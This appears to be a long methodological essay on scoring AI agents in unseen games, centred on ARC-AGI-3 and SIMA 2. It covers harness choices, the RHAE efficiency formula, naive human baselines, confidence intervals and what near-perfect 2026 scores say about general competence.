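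When Zeng and colleagues first announced Schema in July, they reported 98.98% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For the Claude result, they ran every game with Opus 4.8, then reran games that scored below 80 with Fable 5, a stronger model. For the Sol result, they ran every game at extra-high effort, then reran games below 80 at maximum effort. They kept the higher score for each game they reran.

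The per-game scores they published in September show how much this rule can add. Opus 4.8 averaged 86.1% in Schema, scoring below 80% on six of the 25 games. Replacing those six scores with Fable 5's raises the average to 96.8%. The July figure was therefore not the score of any one agent, though it did not exaggerate what Schema could do with the best available model, since Fable 5 alone averaged 99.2%. The rule would inflate results even with a single model. An agent that scores 100 on a game half the time and 0 otherwise averages 50. If testers rerun it once after each failure and keep the better score, it averages 75.

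Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a cleaner comparison, in which two harnesses used the same Gemini model and matching interfaces and ran every public game once, without picking the best attempts. Continual Harness scores only 20.5% on the community leaderboard, but the meaning of that score is clear.

Schema's developers could see the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so they could have fitted the harness to that type of game without building in any answers. But Zeng and colleagues also tested it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. Over three runs at medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public DiG-bench games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, the averages were 20.3 and 18.0. These results are good evidence that Schema's method works beyond ARC-AGI-3, and they suggest that a harness matters less at higher effort.

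### The 2026 competition systems

In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where entries run offline on modest hardware, Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with The Duck, built on an open model with 27 billion parameters. The Duck converts the game into Python variables and lets the model write and run code, as the Duke harness does. When the conversation gets too long, it discards the oldest messages. The team found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised.

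The second-placed entry, Reki, gave pictures of the board to a different open model and asked it for one to four actions at a time. Its fixed rules for exploratory clicks favoured small, rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons. With rules like these, the agent's score partly reflects the designer's knowledge of the games. The third-placed entry, forge, could generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but its best run had all the extra features turned off. Its author also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the competition leaderboard.

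By December, Tufa Labs had won the final competition with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the running leaderboard, had its agents try short batches of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Six hours into the run, one version also switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning. This switch is compatible with a zero-shot test because Frieder did no training on the test games.

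The winning competition score of 72.56% can't be validly compared with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, because competition agents could use code, while the Standard harness gives a model no tools. The two systems probably also played different hidden games.

### A common harness or each maker's own settings

ARC Prize designed its official test to resemble the experience of a person who walks into its testing centre unprepared. Every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation argues that a harness full of strategies measures the intelligence of the people who wrote it, and that a truly general system would not need one. In April it illustrated the point with the Human Intelligence Harness, an entry that included as much human knowledge as possible and scored 95.3% on the public games.

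OpenAI objects that nobody uses its models this way. It trains them to keep their reasoning, and its products keep it too, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests the models under conditions they were not built for. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the common harness did not test the two companies' models under the same conditions.

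In response, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. By this standard, retained reasoning and compaction are clearly acceptable, and Reki's clicking rules clearly are not. Schema is harder to classify because its tools are general but its developers had access to the public games while building it.

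The objection to a common harness seems right. Identical conditions hurt models trained to think privately and reply briefly the most, and models that put their thinking into their replies the least. But if each model is tested with its maker's own settings, OpenAI could raise its score by improving compaction, without changing the model's weights. Testers also can't inspect the retained reasoning, because OpenAI's interface passes it along in a form they can't read.

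ARC Prize now reports both setups, which is the best solution available. The Provider Adapter better estimates what a customer would get from the model. The Standard harness is better for comparing models over time, as long as ARC Prize leaves it unchanged. It can also still separate models that score nearly 100% with the adapter.

### What to report

A report of a score on unseen games needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The table shows what that detail would be for GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7%.

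| What to report | Entry for this score |
|---|---|
| Model, effort setting and date | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort, September 2026 |
| Games | The 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games |
| Observations | A 64-by-64 grid of colours, sent as text |
| Actions and timing | Up to seven actions per game; the game waits for the agent |
| Prompt | Told to win; no rules, and no mention of the scoring |
| Memory | Notes in the model's own replies; private reasoning discarded |
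| Tools | None supplied by the harness |
| Action limit | Five times the human median on each level |
| Attempts | One run at this setting; the best of six settings |
| Cost | $26,098 |
| Harness developers' knowledge | The organisers made the games but put no strategies in the harness |

Testers should also publish recordings of the runs where they can. ARC Prize releases replays of individual games, which let outsiders check whether an agent worked out the rules or found a solution by chance.

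## Scoring against people and stating the uncertainty

An agent's success rate depends partly on the check that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The table shows where each of the three kinds of check in *SIMA 2* works and how it can go wrong.

| Check | Example | Where it works | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's internal state | Wood has entered the inventory | Research environments, and Minecraft through MineDojo | A mistake in the program that reads the state |
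| On-screen text and pixels | A pop-up confirms that the player has wood | Commercial games such as ASKA | Misread text, or a message that appears for another reason |
| Human raters | Five people each judge the video | Almost any task | Disagreement, or a detail that the video doesn't show clearly |

Internal state is the best evidence, but a program can still misinterpret it. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes the evaluator released with AERA, an agent for ARC-AGI-3. The evaluator recorded a game as solved whether the agent had won, lost or received no reply from the game. *Kepler* (2026) reports a subtler fault. Its agent scored 100 on a local copy of the ARC-AGI-3 engine that accepted clicks outside the grid, but the score fell to 94.42 when the official server replayed the moves and rejected those clicks. Replaying the recorded moves in an independent copy of the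 game is an easy way to catch both faults.

In commercial games, software that reads on-screen text can misread unusual fonts, and some outcomes produce no on-screen message. When the SIMA Team tightened its checks for SIMA 2, SIMA 1's success rates fell below those published in 2024, although the agent had not changed, so success rates from the two versions of the test are not comparable.

False passes distort scores most when the agent is weak, as agents often are in unfamiliar games. If a check recognises every real success but also passes 5% of failures, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will score 81%, a negligible error. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time will score 14.5%, so almost a third of its recorded successes will be false.

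Human raters disagree, so the SIMA Team used five per video. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. Extra raters don't help if they all make the same mistake, for instance because the instruction doesn't say how much wood is enough.

### First-time players as a yardstick

A 20% success rate may be poor or excellent, depending on how hard the tasks are. To judge it, testers need a *naive human baseline*, the performance of people playing the game for the first time.

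The SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. The players received written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics, but no help with particular tasks. The tasks were evidently hard, since on their first attempts the players succeeded on only roughly 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks from MineDojo and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2's performance is approaching that of a person new to the game.

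The human success rates are imprecise. They match 3 successes out of 16 for MineDojo and 8 out of 25 for ASKA. If each task contributed one attempt, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 4% to 46% for MineDojo and from 15% to 54% for ASKA. The 19% human rate on MineDojo is also not comparable with the 26 of 50 MineDojo task types that SIMA 2 completed, because that count is not a success rate.

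People also stop being naive quickly. The SIMA Team found that a player could learn the game's mechanics and the layout of its world within two or three tasks. A tester who wants ten naive attempts at each of 25 tasks, and lets each person try only two, needs 125 people. SIMA 2 has a short memory, so it gains much less from earlier tasks than a person does.

When they failed, people were more likely to run out of time, while agents tended to explore badly. In the training games, where the comparison players were experienced, some time limits were as short as three seconds. Those players lost time to inattention at the start, delays in the testing system and fiddly controls, and they did better with no limit. A human baseline with a time limit therefore partly measures how fast people can use a keyboard. Testers can report human scores with and without the limit, as the SIMA Team did for experienced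 players. The team warns against reading too much into direct comparisons between SIMA 2 and people.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 counts players' actions instead of timing them. Its score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), compares the number of actions an agent needs to finish each level with the number that first-time players needed. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions.

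ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the human baseline for a level as the *upper median* number of actions among the people who completed it. This is the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. With four or five people, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

Let h be the human baseline for level l and a the agent's number of actions. The score for a completed level is

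S(l) = min(1.15, (h / a)²),

and an unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k of them, its score for the game is

E = min( (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S(1) + … + n·S(n)) / (1 + … + n) ).

The first term is a ceiling equal to the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the unweighted average of E over all games.

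Consider a game with five levels, in which the agent fails the last one.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 6.28 |

The agent scores 6.28/15, or 41.9%. This is below the ceiling of 10/15, or 66.7%, so the ceiling doesn't change the score. If the agent had used half the human action count on all four completed levels, each would earn 1.15 and the weighted average would be 76.7%, but the ceiling would limit the game score to 66.7%.

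The published scoring rules are inconsistent. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* caps each level's score at 115%, but its formula, min(1.15, h/a)², squares the cap and allows 132%. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes another agent for the benchmark, reports that the official scorecards use the 115% cap. The difference affects only agents that beat people on some levels and lose to them on others. If the agent above had finished level 3 in 20 actions, it would have scored 44.9% under the scorecard rule and 48.3% under the printed formula.

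### What the formula rewards

The ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio to penalise agents that win by trying everything. An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for the level instead of 50%, and one that uses ten times as many earns 1%. The foundation scores each level separately so that long levels don't outweigh short ones. In vc33, for example, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five.

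The commenter momom2 objects that this makes RHAE informative mainly for agents already close to human performance. That seems right, because an agent that needs five times as many actions as people scores 4% and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Those scores look alike on a leaderboard, although the first agent is twice as efficient.

RHAE also cannot distinguish between agents that reach the maximum score. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built a harness that lets a model look back at pictures of earlier screens. With it, Claude Opus 5 scored 100.00 on the 25 public games using 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baselines. Lehmann and colleagues report a score of 100.00 with the same model and 6,641 actions. Action totals and costs are more useful than scores for comparing these agents.

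An agent can score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. If it earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, it can use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. ARC Prize therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level. In one setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% and, according to ARC Prize, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

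A low score can result from inefficient play or from unfinished levels, so testers should report the two separately. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) completed 143 of the 183 public levels and earned the maximum 115% on 62% of those. Its overall score was 59.4%, and most of the missing points probably came from the 40 levels it never finished. An agent that finished every level with about 30% more actions than people would get about the same RHAE score.

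Benchmarks that use the same formula can set 100% at different levels of human performance. *Witness* (2026), a set of puzzles with undisclosed rules, uses RHAE, but its baseline is the average of successful plays by its own team members, who had not seen the rules. They may well be better at puzzles than the public, so a score on *Witness* is not comparable with one on ARC-AGI-3.

### How people can score both 100% and 48%

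The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true, because the 100% is the share of games that humans can solve, not the average person's score.

At least two people finished each game, so every game is solvable. The baseline scores 100% by definition, because its score is the median player's action count divided by itself. That median includes only people who completed the level, so anyone who gave up earlier scores 0 on the level but doesn't affect its baseline.

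Suppose ten people play a five-level game. Five finish it with exactly the baseline number of actions on every level and score 100%. The other five match the baseline on the first two levels and then give up, so each scores 3/15, or 20%. The group's average is 60%, even though the game is solvable and the baseline is 100%.

ARC Prize's published data on the public games fit this explanation. They cover 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) reached the end of the game. Partial credit for unfinished games and imperfect efficiency in finished ones could easily produce an average near 48%. From the published graphs, momom2 estimated a wider range of 40% to 80%.

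The baseline is also harder to match in some games than in others. All ten players finished r11l, so its last-level baseline comes from the sixth-fastest of the ten. Only two of 14 players finished bp35, so its last-level baseline comes from the slower of those two. An agent that scores 100% on r11l has matched a typical member of the public, but one that does so on the last level of bp35 has matched someone who got further than 12 of the 14 people tested.

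The 48% figure, too, reflects more than ability. Participants had limited time and earned a bonus for each game they solved, so moving on from a hard game could pay better than persisting. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed, which suggests that many people stopped before they ran out of ideas. The foundation excluded some sessions in which people rushed through the games, and including them would presumably lower the average.

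The same confusion affected the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize listed its human score as 100% because at least two people had solved each task. The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the benchmark's technical report that the average participant scored 53% or less on the semi-private tasks. A model that scored 60% would be far below the first figure but above the second, so evaluators should report both.

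### Why the baseline moved to the median player

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the rule excluded the best player as a possible outlier. An agent could score at most 100% on a level. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

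Luck was the main reason for changing the baseline. In at least one level, the player had to make an early choice without knowing enough to tell which option was shorter. A person who guessed correctly could set a baseline that an equally good player, or agent, could not match after guessing wrong. The old cap also meant that someone who beat the baseline easily on every level but one would still score below 100%, because the other levels could not make up for the weak one.

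Suppose the second-best player needed 15 actions on a level and the median player needed 20. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 56% under the old rule, which used the second-best player as the baseline, and 100% under the new one, which uses the median. The change is largest for games that many people finish. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, so the second-best player is also the upper median and the baseline stays the same.

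ARC Prize put the net effect on scores at about half a percentage point. The foundation also republished 15 games on the same day, and *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that their total baseline rose from 9,215 to 10,253 actions. It describes the games whose baselines rose as harder, but a reference player who took more actions would also raise the baselines, even if the games had not changed. A higher baseline also raises the score for a given number of actions. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the change should rescore the old runs from their recorded actions.

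The new baseline is still noisy because it comes from about ten people at most, and squaring magnifies the error. If the measured baseline is 10% below the median for the wider population, an agent that matches the population median scores 81% on the level.

### The game is the unit of sampling

The other main source of uncertainty is the choice of games. A tester who wants to know how well an agent plays unseen games in general has to treat each game as one observation, however many times the agent plays it. Ten attempts at ASKA all involve the same menus, rules and art style, so an agent that can't use the crafting menu may fail all ten for that reason.

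Let B be the *standard deviation* of the agent's true scores across games, a measure of how much they typically differ from the average. Let W be the standard deviation between attempts at the same game. With G games and n attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = √( B²/G + W²/(G × n) ).

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. The table assumes that B is 40 points and W is 30.

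| Design | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 games, 1 attempt each | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 games, 10 attempts each | 100 | 13.0 points |
| 10 games, 100 attempts each | 1,000 | 12.7 points |
| 100 games, 1 attempt each | 100 | 5.0 points |

A tester who ran ten attempts at each of ten games and treated them as 100 independent results would calculate a standard error of about 5 points, when the true figure is 13. This kind of error is realistic, because attempts at the same task had a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks. With ten attempts per task, ignoring that correlation would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

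Tasks from the same game are not always correlated. *OpenGameEval*, whose tasks involve writing programs inside a game engine, recalculated its intervals using whole game files as the unit. The correlation within files was about zero, and the standard errors were on average only 6% larger. Testers with enough games can run the same check.

With one score for each of G games, the 95% margin is about t × s/√G, where s is the standard deviation of those scores. The multiplier t is close to 2 when there are many games and much larger when there are few, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of s. The table uses an s of 40 points, which is plausible when an agent solves some games almost perfectly and makes almost no progress in others.

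| Games | Multiplier | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 359 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | 29 points |
| 25 | 2.06 | 17 points |
| 55 | 2.00 | 11 points |

With 55 games, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the semi-private set would have an interval from about 52% to 74%. With two games, the margin would be 359 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the interval would rule nothing out. SIMA 2 has success rates for only two held-out games, ASKA and Minecraft. Those rates describe its performance in these games but can't support an estimate of its average over unseen games.

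The calculation also assumes that the games are a random sample. At best, the ARC-AGI-3 interval covers games that the same studio might have made. It doesn't cover ASKA. The SIMA Team chose its games partly by what it could license, and no formula can correct for that. If we only want to know how the agent does on these 55 games, the variation between games doesn't matter, and the uncertainty comes from the agent's results varying between attempts.

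### Resampling the games

Game scores often pile up near 0 and 100, where the simple formula works badly. The usual alternative is the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much an average would vary by drawing new samples from the observed results. *ClawsBench* describes a version that accounts for the grouping and applies directly to games.

1. Average the repeated runs of each game, so that every game has one score.
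2. Draw as many games as the test contains, at random and with replacement. Some games will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the scores of the games drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the interval.

To compare two agents, testers should run both on the same games and record the difference in score on each game. This paired comparison removes the variation caused by some games being hard for every agent. If each agent's scores vary by 40 points between games but the difference between them varies by only 15, the margin of error on the average difference over 55 games is about 4 points. The difference between two agents can therefore be reliable even when their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

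Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the sample is tiny. If an agent scores 20% on one game and 30% on another, every resampled average lies between 20% and 30%, so the interval looks precise but is almost meaningless. *AstroAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning space missions, has five cases in each category. It warns that when an agent scores zero on all five, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, although the agent might succeed on a sixth.

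Perfect scores, such as Han and colleagues' 25 games at 100.00, would also give a zero-width interval. But by the calculation used earlier for perfect scores on seeds, an agent with 25 perfect games out of 25 could still fall short on up to 11% of similar games. With 55 perfect games out of 55, the limit is about 5%.

### Repeated runs and separate scores

Resampling games shows how much the score depends on which games were chosen, but not how much the agent's result on a given game would change if it played again. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune other machine-learning systems, reports the two separately. It warns that for models it ran only once, its intervals don't measure variation between runs.

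Scores can vary widely between runs of the same system. *AstroAgentBench* ran one system three times on the same five cases and got averages of 43.8, 26.9 and 34.0. On one case, the system scored 54.8 the first time and 0 the next two times. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a single playthrough of each public game. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 overall, with 58.1% against 41.3%, but on ft09 GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. With one run of each, we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 is better at ft09 or the difference is due to chance.

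A stable average can also hide variation between runs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an unchanged agent on the same customer-service tasks three days later. The average success rate did not change, but the 95% interval for the change was about −7 to +7 points, so the study treats differences of a few points on those tasks as ordinary variation.

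To estimate performance on unseen games, money is usually better spent on more games than on more runs of each game, as the standard-error formula shows. But building a new game costs far more than rerunning an old one, and a secret set has a fixed size, so three runs per game is a reasonable compromise. The second version of *Tycho* uses that number. Testers should publish the average of the runs and the variation between them.

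Evaluators should also publish each game's score separately. An average of 50% could come from an agent that is mediocre at every game or from one that masters half and fails the rest, and these agents would need different improvements. Separate scores also let readers exclude a game that turns out to have a faulty success check or to have been in the training data, then recalculate the average and its interval. For ARC-AGI-3, it would be useful to list each game's completed levels, the number of actions the agent and the baseline took on each level, and the number of people who finished. For bp35, this would show that the human baseline on the last level comes from two people.

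## What a good score says about general competence

Researchers who report an agent's score on 25 or 55 games usually want to draw conclusions about games and tasks outside the sample. A margin of error covers only other games of the same kind, but most of the claims people care about are broader.

### What the test makers claim

*SIMA 2* presents a "generalist embodied agent", meaning one that acts inside many different worlds, and reports "robust generalization to previously unseen environments". The paper also expresses the hope that skills learned in games will eventually transfer to robots.

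Google DeepMind has since been more careful about claims of generality. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), an article for the company, calls SIMA a generalist agent but describes a "truly general gaming agent" as something that would be useful if it existed. It says that SIMA 2 achieves human-like play in No Man's Sky, Valheim and Hydroneer, but the agent trained on all three, so that claim isn't about unseen games.

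*ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as being able to learn everything that people can learn, and to do so just as efficiently. ARC Prize builds its benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that ability. If an AI can't learn a game that ordinary people can, there is a gap, but other gaps may remain even after AI can learn the game. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

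OpenAI was bolder in September 2026. It announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the start of that era, which is a looser claim than saying that Astra had passed a test for AGI.

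### The steps from a score to a general claim

To get from "succeeded on these games" to "competent in general", someone has to accept four things:

1. The agent really did succeed on these games, in a setup that the report describes.
2. The games represent a wider class of games.
3. They were new in the relevant sense, so that the score reflects learning and not preparation.
4. The skill carries over to tasks that aren't games.

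Sound scoring can establish the first claim, but the others need separate evidence, and SIMA 2 has little for the second. Its two scored games, ASKA and Minecraft, are both about gathering, crafting and fighting. Moufarek and Bolton list what an agent must be able to do in a long-running online game such as EVE Online: learn new skills without forgetting old ones, remember far more than a model can hold in its context, plan over weeks or longer, and deal with many other players. SIMA 2's tests on held-out games measured none of these abilities. The results do support the claim that SIMA 2 is more general than SIMA 1, since SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 Minecraft task types and SIMA 1 completed 2.

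ARC-AGI-3 has far more games, but they all follow one studio's conventions. Testers can run the same agent on games made by another group to find out how much it benefits from knowing those conventions.

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) provides a good set of games for this. Its 70 games consist of short strings of text, and players have to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without being told the rules and 69 when the researchers supplied them in plain language, so finding the rules is clearly the hard part. For every game, at least one person won at the first attempt, though the players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts.

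The results on transfer are mixed. Prime Agent, an agent product running Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the 20 hardest text games it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. This may be because the basic harness already kept the model's reasoning and almost all of its history, which left less for Prime Agent to add. Most models also played each game only once, so the scores may be noisy.

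GPT-6 Astra's results are more encouraging. In the basic harness at maximum effort, it won an average of 18.0 of the 21 public text games in Zeng and colleagues' tests. This is the best evidence so far that its skill at discovering rules extends beyond one studio's conventions.

### New to the system, or new to its developers

The third step depends on a distinction from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system, and *developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developers.

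Generalising in the second sense, to situations the developers did not anticipate either, is much harder, because the system cannot rely on knowledge they built in for those situations. A hand-written chess program can handle positions that have never occurred before, but only because its programmers anticipated that kind of position. It generalises in the first sense, and most of the intelligence involved is the programmers'.

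| Test | New to the system? | New to the developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh Procgen seeds | Yes | No, they know the game |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Probably | Partly, since the team chose the game and had trained the agent on a similar one |
| Reki, the competition entry with fixed clicking rules, on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes | The games were new, but the format was not |
| GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | Yes, unless they leaked | The games were new, but the format was not |

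*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, describes developer-aware generalisation as generalisation to test tasks that differ from any training data. This condition is weaker than Chollet's because developers can prepare a system for a type of task without showing it the test tasks, for example by training it on look-alike games.

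*ARC-AGI-3* says that its official scores represent developer-aware generalisation in a new domain, because the foundation reports only systems that nobody has specially prepared. This claim was most plausible when the benchmark was new. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, every AI company had had months to study the grid, the controls and the scoring rule, so the domain was no longer new to their engineers, though the hidden games could still be.

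### The case that Astra learns fast

The near-perfect scores of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with OpenAI's memory features. In that run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and, according to ARC Prize, averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. The baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, so it is harder to beat than a typical player. An agent that wins in about half the moves a successful person needs has little room for trial and error during the game.

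The result also went against ARC Prize's predictions before launch that action efficiency would keep separating people from AI, and that even a model that solved a game would explore far more than a person. ARC Prize now says that leading models show something closer to an all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands a game's mechanics.

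Replays show some of how Astra does this. In a separate run with tools on tu93, a maze game with guards, it appeared to learn the game one mechanic at a time. It wrote a program to find routes, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which cites The Decoder, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as expected and moved a forecast for AGI earlier. This is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that it is not claiming Astra is AGI, since the forecast is about when AGI will arrive. Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim limited to performance on that test.

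### The case for caution

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly limited in scope and format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. The games are turn-based so that they test reasoning rather than reflexes or perception. A model receives the exact colour of every cell as text and has no time limit. ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore don't measure the skills SIMA 2 needs to find a tree in a video frame and reach it while the game keeps running.

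Battleday and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. They think reading the grid is part of what made ARC-AGI-3 hard for models, and the ideas behind its games are simpler than the ideas behind their own. They translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into short text strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. The same model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games in March.

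The two results came from different games and harnesses, so the grid can't account for the whole gap between them. Both complaints can still be right, because the grid spares a model from recognising objects in a cluttered picture but makes it work out shapes and positions from thousands of symbols. If so, part of the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% came from better grid-reading and memory, and the ability to discover rules improved by less than the scores suggest.

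Outsiders also can't check the most important claim, that nobody prepared the model for this kind of game. Independent researchers can test only on the public games, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* interprets its near-maximum scores on those games as saturation of the public set alone. OpenAI says in a footnote that its two changes to the harness do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but the footnote doesn't cover what the training data contained.

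Another doubt concerns the word "efficiently" in ARC Prize's definition of AGI. The foundation lists several resources that a system might use efficiently, including data, time, computing power and risk, but chose to count only actions. Astra's 98.6% run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 25 times as much as a person. The price of computing will probably fall, but for now the claim of human-level efficiency holds only for the number of actions, not for cost.

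Winning in few moves doesn't show what an agent learned. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that the same score can come from a general idea, a memorised pattern or a large hidden search. They propose two kinds of controlled change.

The first test checks whether an agent can carry an idea from one task to another. Testers change either the surface of a task or its underlying rule, and check that the agent's behaviour changes only when the rule does. Kim and Kim write this as ΔC ∼ ΔB, where ΔC is the change in the task's relevant structure and ΔB is the change in behaviour. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, new colours should not change the agent's plan, while a new effect for one key should change only the part of the plan that uses that key.

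The second test checks whether the agent revises its beliefs within a task. Testers introduce an observation that contradicts the agent's current theory and see whether it corrects the part that was wrong. An agent that only tries more options may also reach the goal, but it hasn't shown that it learned from the contradiction. Kim and Kim treat both approaches as legitimate but say that they support different claims.

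Their argument weakens Astra's result less than it would weaken a plain success rate, because a low action count rules out blind search in the game, though not a long search in the model's private reasoning.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AGI, raised a similar question on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of the game. But he thought the key unknown was how robust that ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (reported by TNW).

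### Do scores on unseen games predict anything else?

Chollet helped design all three ARC benchmarks, each meant to measure the ability to handle new problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Vahdati and colleagues, and then 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Near-mastery of the first was almost no guide to performance on the third, which required exploration. The survey reports that other kinds of system also dropped sharply from one version to the next. Models closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 within months, but anyone who had inferred in February that Opus 4.6 could learn new tasks in general would have been wrong about the next test.

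The three models in the following table were all among the leaders in the summer of 2026, but their scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ enormously. The first row shows those scores, measured on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. The other rows come from OpenAI's announcement of Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
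| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics) | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 30.3% | 22.0% | 42.4% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |

The three models rank in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3 in the next three tests but not in the last three. The order matches in fewer than half of the capability tests for which OpenAI lists all three models, and most of the matches are long tasks that a model carries out on a computer. Those tasks also require a model to act, look at the result and adjust, which may explain the pattern. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only three models, OpenAI chose the tests, and newer models tend to be better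 at most things whether or not they can learn games.

The size of the gains is more telling, because it shows that a large improvement on unseen games doesn't imply a large improvement everywhere. Between Sol and Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose eightfold and the AutomationBench score more than doubled, but the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, barely moved. Epoch AI's own index, which also combines many benchmarks, rose from 162 to 166. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports for Epoch that Astra still trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering part of the index, 164 to 167.

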